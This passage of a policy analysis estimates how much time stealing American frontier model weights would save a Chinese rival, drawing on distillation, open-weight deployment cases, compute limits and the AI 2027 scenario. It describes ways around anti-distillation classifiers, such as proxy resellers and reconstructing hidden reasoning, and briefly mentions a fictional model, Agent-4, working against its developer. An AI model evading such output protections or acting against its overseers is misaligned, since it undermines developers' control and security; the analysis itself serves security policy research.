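DeepSeek has invented methods that save a good deal of compute, and companies short of chips have a strong reason to look for them. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A lasting tenfold saving would be worth about 11 months in the formula. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked, and it released R1 openly, so American companies could learn from it too. Leaders can also run more experiments, and some methods save more compute on larger models. Epoch AI adds that leaders pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic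 earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI expects the leaders to find new methods at least as fast as the followers.

Copying a published advance is quicker than inventing one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to work on it.

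These cases give a rough floor for the catch-up time after a breakthrough. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to work out which details matter and then train a model, and Epoch AI assumes the training alone would take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not freed them from experimenting. A thief with the weights skips both the experiments and the training run for that model. If absorption takes two months, as in the earlier example, a theft would save five months on an advance as hard to reproduce as AlphaFold 2, but only two months on a reasoning model that the follower could copy in four.

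Ideas and staff also move from followers to leaders. American companies read the academic literature and can study any open-weight model, and many researchers leave universities with few chips for companies with many. Epoch AI doubts that such exchanges come close to making up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### If the leaders block distillation

American companies can do more to prevent distillation than any other form of borrowing. The Hindustan Times reports that, by Anthropic's count, five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI have since closed a loophole that exposed their models' full reasoning, and both use classifiers to flag extraction attempts. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

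Followers that harvested 90 to 99 per cent less data, which is Anthropic's figure, wouldn't necessarily lose the same share of the benefit. If a company had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a 90 per cent cut would leave it 10 billion, more than twice what DeepSeek needed for the R1 experiments. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1 billion, a quarter of what DeepSeek needed. The comparison is rough, because those experiments produced small models and hidden reasoning makes each remaining token less useful. Still, going from a 90 to a 99 per cent cut could set followers back more than going from no cut to 90 per cent.

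Followers also have ways around the new defences, as Anthropic expects. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies and some sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

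Coding is the hardest area to protect from distillation. When Claude works as a programming assistant, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so its actions are visible even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can check the resulting code automatically and train on whatever works. Blocking distillation may lengthen the catch-up time much more for mathematics than for software, which makes up most of AI research.

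If distillation stopped completely, the benchmark gap would widen only slowly. It measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, so it could grow by at most a month each month. The time the follower would need to catch up without theft would lengthen at once. If IFP's figures held, the follower would take up to 13 months to reach today's frontier with only its own compute, instead of 6.5. It would probably need less, since it would keep what it has already learned. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil.

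A stolen model would then save much more time:

| Distillation | Catch-up time without theft | Saved if absorption takes 2 months | Saved if absorption takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Recovers half as much | about 10 months | about 8 months | about 4 months |
| Stops | 13 months | 11 months | 7 months |

If rivals are slow to absorb a stolen model, stealing weights is barely worthwhile while distillation works, but well worthwhile once it stops working. Successfully protecting models' outputs therefore gives rivals more reason to steal the weights. IFP's policy report recommends better protection for both outputs and weights.

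The problem is greater for unreleased models, because followers have no outputs to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. The delay would not affect a thief inside the company.

Tighter chip controls have a less certain effect. By IFP's figures, each halving of a follower's compute adds about three months to its catch-up time. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Such a company would gain more months from a stolen model but would also need longer to put it to use.

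## What openly released weights show about absorption time

How many months a theft saves depends heavily on absorption time, but nobody has publicly documented a thief absorbing a frontier model. Open-weight models are the closest observable case, because a company that downloads one holds weights that someone else trained, and the dates when companies started using them are often public.

Absorption happens in overlapping stages. The new holder has to get the model running, then serve it to many users at once. It may also adapt the model to new tasks and build a better model from it. Work on adapting the model can start as soon as one copy runs.

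### From download to service

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Microsoft had it on its cloud nine days later (*DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, 2025). Huawei's cloud unit and SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, worked through the Lunar New Year holiday and announced their service on 1 February (Jiang, *Tech war*, South China Morning Post). Tencent followed on 2 February and Alibaba on 3 February, according to the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. ByteDance launched its service on 4 February, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Launch DeepSeek Models via Cloud Platforms*. By 16 February, 27 days after the release, every agency of Shenzhen's city government had services built on R1, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025).

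The cloud companies' intervals of 9 to 15 days are probably too short to apply to a new model. R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3, which had been public since 26 December 2024, so software written to run V3 could run R1 with little change. According to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025), SiliconFlow was serving V3 on Huawei's chips before R1 came out, though Caixin labels the timeline as AI-generated. Counting from V3's release, Huawei's service took 37 days to launch.

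An announcement also doesn't show how well a service ran or how many people could use it. Huawei claimed that its version performed as well as DeepSeek's models did on the best foreign chips, but Jiang noted that Huawei did not name the chips it was using. Tencent told developers they could deploy R1 in three minutes, but that was how long a customer needed after Tencent's engineers had done the work. A thief would have to do that work itself.

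### Moving a model to Huawei's chips

Chinese developers hold fewer NVIDIA chips than American developers do, so a Chinese thief might need to run a stolen model on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, June 2025) describes how Huawei and SiliconFlow ran R1 on Ascend chips.

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose 671 billion parameters include many small sub-networks called experts. At each layer, the model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. When the experts sit on different chips, the chips have to exchange data constantly, so the engineers replaced the standard method of exchange with one in which each chip writes directly into another's memory. They also converted the weights to 8-bit integers, because the Ascend chip does not support DeepSeek's 8-bit format. Such conversions can make a model worse, but their version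 scored almost the same as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, their version scored 71.7 per cent and DeepSeek's 71.8.

The result was 1,943 tokens per second per chip, slightly more than the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek had reported on NVIDIA's H800. The two systems handled somewhat different workloads, so the comparison shows only that the speeds were similar. Two months later, Huawei's cloud engineers reported 2,400 tokens per second per chip in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). Getting R1 to run on Huawei's chips therefore took weeks, and running it about as efficiently as its developer did took up to five months. The June paper gives no date for its tests, so the engineers may have reached that speed earlier. They also had DeepSeek's published account of how it served the model, which Zuo and colleagues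 describe as a valuable reference.

Huawei announced "full support" for DeepSeek's V4 on 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released a preview, as Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. But the work had started long before, and here too the model's developer helped. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, DeepSeek had spent the previous few months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another chip designer, Cambricon. Developers normally give chipmakers early access before a big release, so counting from the launch date leaves out most of the time the adaptation took.

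Training on Chinese chips is harder than running a finished model on them. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* argues that DeepSeek's attempt to prove Chinese chips were good enough probably led to a failed training run and delayed V4 by months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes V4 as optimised for inference (running the model) on Ascend chips, and judges that DeepSeek still depends extraordinarily on American technology. A thief could skip the training run that produced the stolen model but would still need to do more training to improve it.

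### How many copies a thief could run

Very little hardware is needed to run one copy. Suppose the stolen file holds 2 terabytes and each chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does. Then

> chips for the weights alone = 2,000 ÷ 128 = 15.6, rounded up to 16

Sixteen chips have 2,048 gigabytes of memory, which leaves only 48 for the working memory a model uses to keep track of each conversation. A thief would want more chips, perhaps 24 or 32, but those would fit in three or four ordinary servers. If the file used two bytes per parameter, converting it to one byte would halve the number of chips needed.

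Serving many users takes a much larger group of chips. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights would fit on six chips. Zuo and colleagues used 256, of which 96 read users' prompts and 160 wrote the answers. Spreading the model's experts across so many chips made each answer faster and let the system handle many conversations together. Each answer-writing chip could handle 96 conversations at about 20 tokens a second each, or 8 at about 67 tokens a second each. Averaged over all 256 chips, that is 60 conversations per chip at the slower speed or 5 at the faster one.

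A stolen frontier model could take much more computation to run than R1. The table's figures are for a model that needs ten times as much computation per token, with everything else scaling in proportion. Each chip could then handle 6 slow conversations, or every two chips could handle one fast conversation.

| Chips available | Sets of 2-terabyte weights that fit in memory | Slow conversations at once | Fast conversations at once |
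|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 6,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 160,000 | 10,000 | 960,000 | 80,000 |

The last row shows a leader with 160,000 chips, 16 times as many as a thief with 10,000. Both have the same model, but the leader can run 16 times as many copies of it. All the figures are also optimistic, because the tests behind them used prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Programming assistants often work with much longer prompts, which use more memory and leave room for fewer conversations at once.

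Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* that a developer may want to make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a difficult problem and pick the best. At 1,000 attempts per problem, a thief with 10,000 chips could use its 60,000 conversations at the slow speed to work on only 60 problems at a time. At the fast speed, it could work on 5. It would have to choose between cyber operations, scientific research and commercial customers, while the leader could pursue all of them.

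Lennart Heim, who led RAND's work on compute, makes the same point about whole economies in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He compares chips to factory equipment: a country with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers. He estimates that 300,000 Ascend 910Cs do the work of about 100,000 NVIDIA B200s, so counting Huawei chips as equal to NVIDIA's overstates what a thief can do with them.

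Anyone could download V4's weights, but Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that, in the week after the release, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all asking Huawei for new Ascend 950 chips, whose production was already limited. China's richest technology companies had the model but not enough hardware to use it as widely as they wanted.

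How much this matters depends on what the thief wants. An intelligence service that wanted a model to find software flaws might need only a few hundred chips, so absorption would be nearly complete once the model ran reliably. A state that wanted to use the model across its economy would need many more chips, which stealing the weights would not provide, and it might wait much longer for them than for the software.

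### Adapting a model and building a better one

Many people adapt open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the main public repository. Most of these adaptations are probably small, and the count doesn't show how long a serious one takes.

Cursor, an American company that makes programming assistants, is a better case. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 29 January 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). By 20 March, seven weeks later, Cursor had launched Composer 2, a coding model built on it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in a copy of the environment where customers use the model.

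| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the borrowed model | 36.0 | 65.1 |
| Composer 1.5, Cursor's previous model | 44.2 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |

In seven weeks, Cursor brought a borrowed model from far behind the frontier to within three points of GPT-5.4 on CursorBench. But Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained the model in the same environment it used for the test. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing real software problems, and even that may be an overestimate, because Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup, almost the same as Composer 2's score. Some of the improvement probably came from fitting the model to Cursor's tools.

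Cursor had also already trained two Composer models, and its previous one was better on CursorBench than the model it borrowed. It could run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once for the model to practise on. Even so, one choice about how the chips rounded numbers made the training break down after about a hundred steps. A thief without this experience would need longer than seven weeks.

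By 18 May, three and a half months after the release of Kimi K2.5, Cursor had launched Composer 2.5 on the same base. It matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two coding tests, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. An independent ranking by Artificial Analysis put it third among coding agents (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*). In coding, a narrow but valuable field, a company using someone else's weights therefore overtook the model it started from and reached the frontier.

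Cursor said, according to The Decoder, that 85 per cent of the compute for its model went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 per cent was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. Someone who stole a base model and improved it in this way would then have saved only about a seventh of the compute. Cursor is training its next, much larger model from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times the compute, so it evidently saw limits to what it could build on another company's base model.

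Building a better general model takes longer. Moonshot took five and a half months to get from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3, with its own data, code and staff. A thief would start without the leader's data or code. Methods can spread quickly once someone publishes them. DeepSeek explained R1's training method in a paper, and Brundage mentions a Berkeley researcher who announced a replication of it in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released the model.

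### How theft differs from publication

A developer that publishes a model wants people to use it, so it usually supplies a description of the architecture and code for running the model. Makers of serving software add support soon afterwards. A thief who took only the weights might have none of this. If the architecture was unfamiliar, the thief would have to reconstruct it and then write fast software for it. Google runs its models largely on chips of its own design, so a thief who took both a Google model and its serving code would probably still have to rework the code for NVIDIA or Huawei chips.

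A thief would also find it harder to check that the copy works properly. Huawei and SiliconFlow could compare their version of R1 with DeepSeek's. A thief could compare a stolen copy of a launched model with the leader's public service, at least on requests that the leader's filters allow. A thief who stole an unreleased model would have nothing to compare it with, so a mistake that makes the copy slightly worse could go unnoticed for some time.

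A thief would find little of the outside help that Cursor had as well. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Use of a stolen model would also be hard to hide. Moonshot was responding to reports that Composer 2 was built on its model, which outsiders had worked out within days of Composer 2's launch. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would risk the same discovery, and one who kept it secret would give up most of its commercial value.

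Some of these handicaps may not apply. An insider or hacker who could reach the weights might also reach the serving code and documentation. The leading Chinese developers already run mixture-of-experts models with a trillion parameters, so they might already know the general design of a stolen one. A government could also order Huawei's engineers to help without telling them why.

### A range for each stage

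No source gives ranges for a thief's absorption time. The ranges below are inferred from the open-weight cases, lengthened to account for what a thief would lack, and counted from the day the thief has a complete file. The middle column assumes a competent developer with NVIDIA chips and a stolen model similar in design to its own. The right-hand column assumes Huawei chips or an unfamiliar design.

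| Stage | NVIDIA chips, familiar design | Huawei chips or unfamiliar design |
|---|---|---|
| Running one copy | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 2 months |
| Serving many users | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Adapting it to new tasks | 2 to 4 months | 4 to 8 months |
| Building a better general model | 6 to 12 months | more than a year |

The range for running one copy starts close to the nine days Microsoft needed to put R1 into service. The ranges for serving are based on the 37 days between V3's release and the start of Huawei's service, and on the months engineers needed to make V3's successors run well on Huawei's chips. Adaptation takes longer than Cursor's seven weeks because few thieves would be as well prepared. It also depends on serving, since reinforcement learning requires many copies of the model to attempt tasks at the same time. The range for a better general model is the least certain.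 Its minimum is Moonshot's five and a half months, but DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, which suggests that using Chinese chips could slow the work.

Absorption time in the formula corresponds to the stage of serving many users. With a catch-up time of 6.5 months, a thief with NVIDIA chips would save 3.5 to 5.5 months, and one that relied on Huawei chips would save 0.5 to 3.5 months. Both estimates assume the thief has enough chips for the scale it wants.

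A thief should absorb a second stolen model faster than the first. Companies that had already prepared for V3 put R1 into service in about two weeks, because R1 used the same architecture. A thief who had absorbed one of the leader's models would likewise have the software ready for the next, unless the leader had changed the architecture.

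## Scenario forecasts and expert judgments of the months a theft would save

Subtracting an absorption time from a measured gap works well enough for today's models, which do only part of the work of building their successors. Stealing a model that could do most of that work might save more time. A few forecasters have tried to estimate how much more, but they have published very few numbers. Many of the figures that politicians and companies quote, such as David Sacks's six to nine months, give only the size of the American lead. Others assert that a theft would wipe out the lead, as Ro Khanna did when he wrote of a single click. The most explicit estimate of the lead before and after a theft comes from a fictional scenario.

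### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. In the scenario, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in the middle of 2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI companies around DeepCent. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They wait for a better model than the current one, Agent-1, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has not released. OpenBrain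 detects the theft. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use a multiplier to express how much OpenBrain's own models speed up its research. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. They attribute about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress only about fivefold.

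| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research multiplier |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
| September 2027 | 50 |

DeepCent needs about a month to run Agent-2 almost as efficiently as an American company would, partly because Agent-2 helps with the engineering. By August it has also trained the model further and is two months behind OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, so a rival following the same path two months later would show the same gap. The lower multiplier therefore doesn't show that DeepCent is falling further behind.

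The theft moves DeepCent forward by about four months. If it had stayed six months behind OpenBrain, it would have had a model like Agent-2 in August. Instead, in August it is where OpenBrain was in June. Four months may be too low, because China was already falling behind on algorithms before the theft for lack of good models, and would probably have fallen further behind as OpenBrain sped up.

A comparison within the story supports a gain of this size. Other American companies, which steal nothing, release models in July that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They are about six months behind, even though together they have half of the world's compute and China has only 10 per cent. But spies also passed DeepCent some of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, including the design of Agent-3, and the government had given it most of China's chips. The story doesn't separate the effect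 of the stolen weights from the effects of the secrets and the chips.

A two-month gap in August 2027 is also a much larger gap in capability than two months would be today. At the time of the theft, DeepCent was six months behind, and over those six months OpenBrain's multiplier had risen from somewhere above 1.5 to 3. That gap equals 9 to 18 months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace. The two months from June to August, at multipliers of 10 to 25, equal 20 to 50 months. By this rough count, OpenBrain's lead shrinks by two thirds in calendar time but grows in algorithmic progress.

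The scenario assumes that DeepCent needs only a month to get Agent-2 running well, which is optimistic. In the notes to the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that Huawei's chips account for more than half of the computing power China adds in the year to mid-2026. The open-weight cases suggest that it takes three to six months to get a model serving many users on such chips, which would cut the saving to three months at most. A model as good at engineering as Agent-2 might shorten the work, but nobody has seen a stolen model do that.

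In the story, OpenBrain's safety team suspects in September that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. The team wants to shelve the model, but the leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, Beijing might consider something as drastic as a strike on American data centres, or it might look for a deal.

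### The security forecast behind the theft

Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), the scenario's supplement on security, splits RAND's five levels into two scales, one for protecting weights and one for protecting algorithmic secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months.

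Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at the second security level at the end of 2024, mainly because about a thousand employees at these companies worked with the weights every day. He thought Google might be at the third. He expected the leading companies to reach the third level in 2026, when their models would become useful enough for research to be worth guarding. He estimated that moving from the third level to the fifth would then take about 12 months, even with the government treating it as a top priority. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 just before the companies begin that move.

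Secrets are harder to protect than weights. Dean's test for secrets is whether an attacker can get a tenth of the most important ten kilobytes of new information each month, about a page of text, which an employee could memorise. He estimated that about 2,000 people at the leading American company would have access to such information in 2026. He assumed that 0.5 per cent of such employees were compromised at the start, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and that the share would peak at 1 per cent in 2026. In his forecast, the last Chinese spy loses access in August 2027.

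Some of these forecasts drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security. There was strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Most respondents thought companies would need the government's help to reach the fifth security level, and there was some agreement that this would take more than six months even as a top priority. Respondents also thought it plausible that 200 heavily vetted staff would include a spy or a coerced employee.

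People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than other experts do. Even if they are right, their judgment is only about whether and when a theft would happen. The security polls included no question about how many months a thief would save, so the drop from six months to two rests on the judgment of Kokotajlo and his co-authors.

### One theft or several

In the scenario, weights are stolen only once because OpenBrain responds by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres. Copying the new model, Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would then take a thief more than three months. American intelligence agencies are also confident that they would notice preparations for a larger operation.

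The scenario includes no second theft, but it describes whether China would go on to steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as a toss-up. It leaves a second theft out because the government could make one much harder quite cheaply, and China, only two or three months behind, had little to gain from one.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had commented on the scenario before its release, thought more thefts were likely. He guessed that China would have stolen the later stages of training for Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights as well. He had become less confident in limits on outgoing data, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and a thief might be able to compress the weights further than he had assumed. He still considered a single theft plausible. He noted that OpenBrain has only three main models before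 its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would give China most of what there was to take.

The 2026 market is another reason to expect several thefts. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, so a thief who loses access to OpenBrain loses access to the frontier. In 2026, several American companies were within two or three months of one another, so a thief shut out of one could try another and would lose little by taking the second-best model. In the scenario, the other American companies adopt only some of OpenBrain's new protections.

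In early 2025, after DeepSeek's releases convinced many people that China was catching up, Greenblatt had argued in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that the releases changed little for anyone who expected powerful AI soon. He thought American companies would not be secure in time, so China would probably steal their models and algorithmic secrets anyway. If a Chinese company took the lead and stopped publishing its weights, he expected the United States to steal from it. He therefore expected the two sides to be roughly equal, except in compute and perhaps in how well they used their models.

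He expected the chance of theft to depend on how capable the model was. A model that made AI researchers' labour ten times as productive would be easy to steal, because security would be at the third level or below, though states might not yet treat it as a top priority. A model that outperformed the best human experts would probably be stolen too. He thought that by the time a model far exceeded human ability, security would have improved enough to prevent its theft, partly with the help of AI systems.

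Greenblatt gave no figure in months. His view implies that the lead left after a theft is about as long as the thief needs to absorb the stolen model. He expected that to be quick, because the model itself would speed up the work and China already had competent developers. The two sides would then be equal except in compute, but that difference is large, since the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. He accepted this and concluded that chip controls should cover hardware for running models as well as for training them.

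### Aschenbrenner's argument from 2024

*Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that a theft would erase the lead. His claim, which people often repeat too broadly, was about the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, just as such models were about to set off very rapid progress. He argued that China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". He thought stealing GPT-4 without the method behind it would do little for China.

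He expected stolen algorithmic secrets to matter immediately and stolen weights to matter most later. He thought the secrets would be equivalent to increasing China's compute at least tenfold, and that American companies could gain an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute if they kept their methods secret. At the growth rate behind the Institute for Progress's estimate, a tenfold gain corresponds to about 11 months and a hundredfold gain to about 21. These figures apply only to stolen secrets, not to stolen weights.

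Aschenbrenner gave two answers to people who argued that America would stay ahead even after a leak because it moved faster in other ways. First, China might be able to build much larger data centres than the United States and might take fewer precautions, so equally good models could be enough for it to win. Second, even if America stayed ahead, a lead of one or two months would leave no time for safety work, while a lead of one or two years would. This comparison is the closest he came to estimating how much lead time leaks would erase, and it implies a loss of 11 to 22 months. It assumes a lead of one to two years, which he expected but which did not exist.

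The gap in 2026 was about six months. Its size does not show whether secrets leaked within 12 to 24 months, as Aschenbrenner predicted, because distillation, published research and staff who change jobs would produce the same gap. America still has a large advantage in compute, so his fear that China would outbuild it has not come true so far.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, makes a similar claim without Aschenbrenner's condition about automated research. It puts China 7 to 10 months behind and warns that stolen models could speed up Chinese research enough to bring lasting parity. It suggests that one way this might happen is for Chinese developers to distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones that need fewer chips. It doesn't estimate how long any of this would take. It was written to persuade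 the government to help companies protect unreleased models.

### Statements about the size of the lead

Many of the published estimates of the lead come from people with an interest in the answer. In June 2026, while the Trump administration was debating how to release Anthropic's newest models, Axios reported Sacks's estimate of six to nine months. Sacks is a technology investor who favoured light regulation when he advised the president. People often cite a short lead to argue against rules that would slow American companies, though it is also an argument for better security. Sacks's range fits the measurements made around that time.

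Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good unreleased models, whereas most discussion of unreleased models assumes that they add to the American lead. If Stamos is right, the true lead is shorter than Sacks's figure and a theft would save less time.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that the US government could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, a capability that American developers achieve in 2028 does not reach China until 2029 or 2030. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028.

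The longer lead in Anthropic's forecast depends on the government closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic cites a study that estimates an American compute advantage of about 11 times if controls are tightened. The company sells models that distillers copy and competes with cheap Chinese models, so the policies it asks for would help its business. Its forecast does not account for stolen weights, and a single theft could undo most of the lead it describes.

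The security company Recorded Future (2025) gave one of the lower estimates, three to six months. It based this on public rankings in which people vote between models. The table shows what each estimate would imply for a thief that needed two months to absorb a stolen model, if both sides progressed at the same pace.

| Who | Estimated lead | Months a theft would save |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 4 |
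| The Cipher Brief, 2025 | 7 to 10 months | 5 to 8 |
| Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | 4 to 7 |
| Anthropic, if Washington acts | 12 to 24 months | 10 to 22 |

The estimates from 2025 and 2026 describe leads that existed at the time, and Anthropic's describes a lead that policy might create. None of the four describes what would happen to research after a theft.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

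The two-month gap comes from a story that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote step by step, scrapping it and starting again many times until they found a version plausible. They did not calculate the gap from a model of theft. They did extensive background research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say that "much of this is guesswork". Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got many developments in AI right, and Lifland has ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, but neither record is much evidence of skill at forecasting the effects of a theft.

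The parts of the scenario that cover 2026 can at least be checked.

| Forecast for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China about six months behind at mid-year | CAISI measured six months in June, and the gap on Epoch's index was about five in July |
| China with about 12 per cent of AI compute | The Federal Reserve had put it at 14 per cent in October 2025 |
| Leading American companies at the third security level | The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it |
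| Almost half of China's AI compute in one collective by mid-year | At least seven Chinese developers were producing strong models in June |
| One American company three to nine months ahead of the others | The leading American companies were within two or three months of one another |

The count of seven developers comes from *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report on Chinese AI. The forecasts that held up concern the period before a theft. The merger of Chinese companies matters more for what happens afterward, because it gives DeepCent half as much compute as OpenBrain and lets it keep up after February 2027. Without a merger, a Chinese thief in 2026 would have had perhaps a sixteenth of the leader's compute. It could still have copied the leader's model but would probably have struggled to stay only two months behind.

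The estimate also depends heavily on how much a stolen model speeds up research. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that stealing Agent-1 could raise the speed of China's algorithmic research by nearly 50 per cent. Since algorithms account for half of progress, China's overall progress would be about 25 per cent faster, which would put it one and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been after half a year. Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic research, which doubles the overall pace and would put China six months ahead over the same period. Both figures are upper limits, because China would already have some help from its own models and would have fewer chips to run the stolen one on. On these figures, waiting to steal Agent-2 could bring up to four times the gain in research speed.

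*AI 2027* depicts roughly the outcome its writers considered most likely, but their median dates were later, and they thought events after 2026 could move about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. In the scenario, AI systems can do all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

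The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a policy instead of forecasting the race. It depicts a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it puts superintelligence in 2030, compared with the end of 2027 in the earlier story. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the plan as relying on great openness about AI research in both countries. If both sides did share their methods, spies would have fewer secrets to steal, and a stolen model would be easier to use.

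If Kokotajlo's later dates are right, a theft in early 2027 would yield a model less useful for research than Agent-2, and the thief would save closer to the few months implied by the benchmark gap. A state that expected only one successful theft would then have a reason to wait a year or more, though American companies might improve their security in the meantime.

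## Growth models of whether a robbed leader pulls ahead again

A thief that gets a stolen model working in two months still has fewer chips and less experience than the developer it stole from. If those disadvantages originally put it seven months behind, they should eventually do so again. Economic growth models give a rough idea of how long that would take and of the conditions under which it would never happen.

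### A lead that grows back

The simplest model of such a recovery is an exponential curve, in which the leader regains a fixed share of the lead it has yet to recover in each period. The curve below is only an illustration, because nobody has data from real thefts to fit it to.

> gap(t) = G − (G − A) × e^(−t/T)

Here t is the number of months since the thief's copy started working. G is the normal gap, the lead that the two sides' compute and talent would sustain without a theft. A is the gap just after the theft, which in the simple case equals the absorption time. T is the time constant, the number of months the gap takes to regain 63 per cent of what it lost.

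With G at 7 months, A at 2 and T at 12, the gap one year later is

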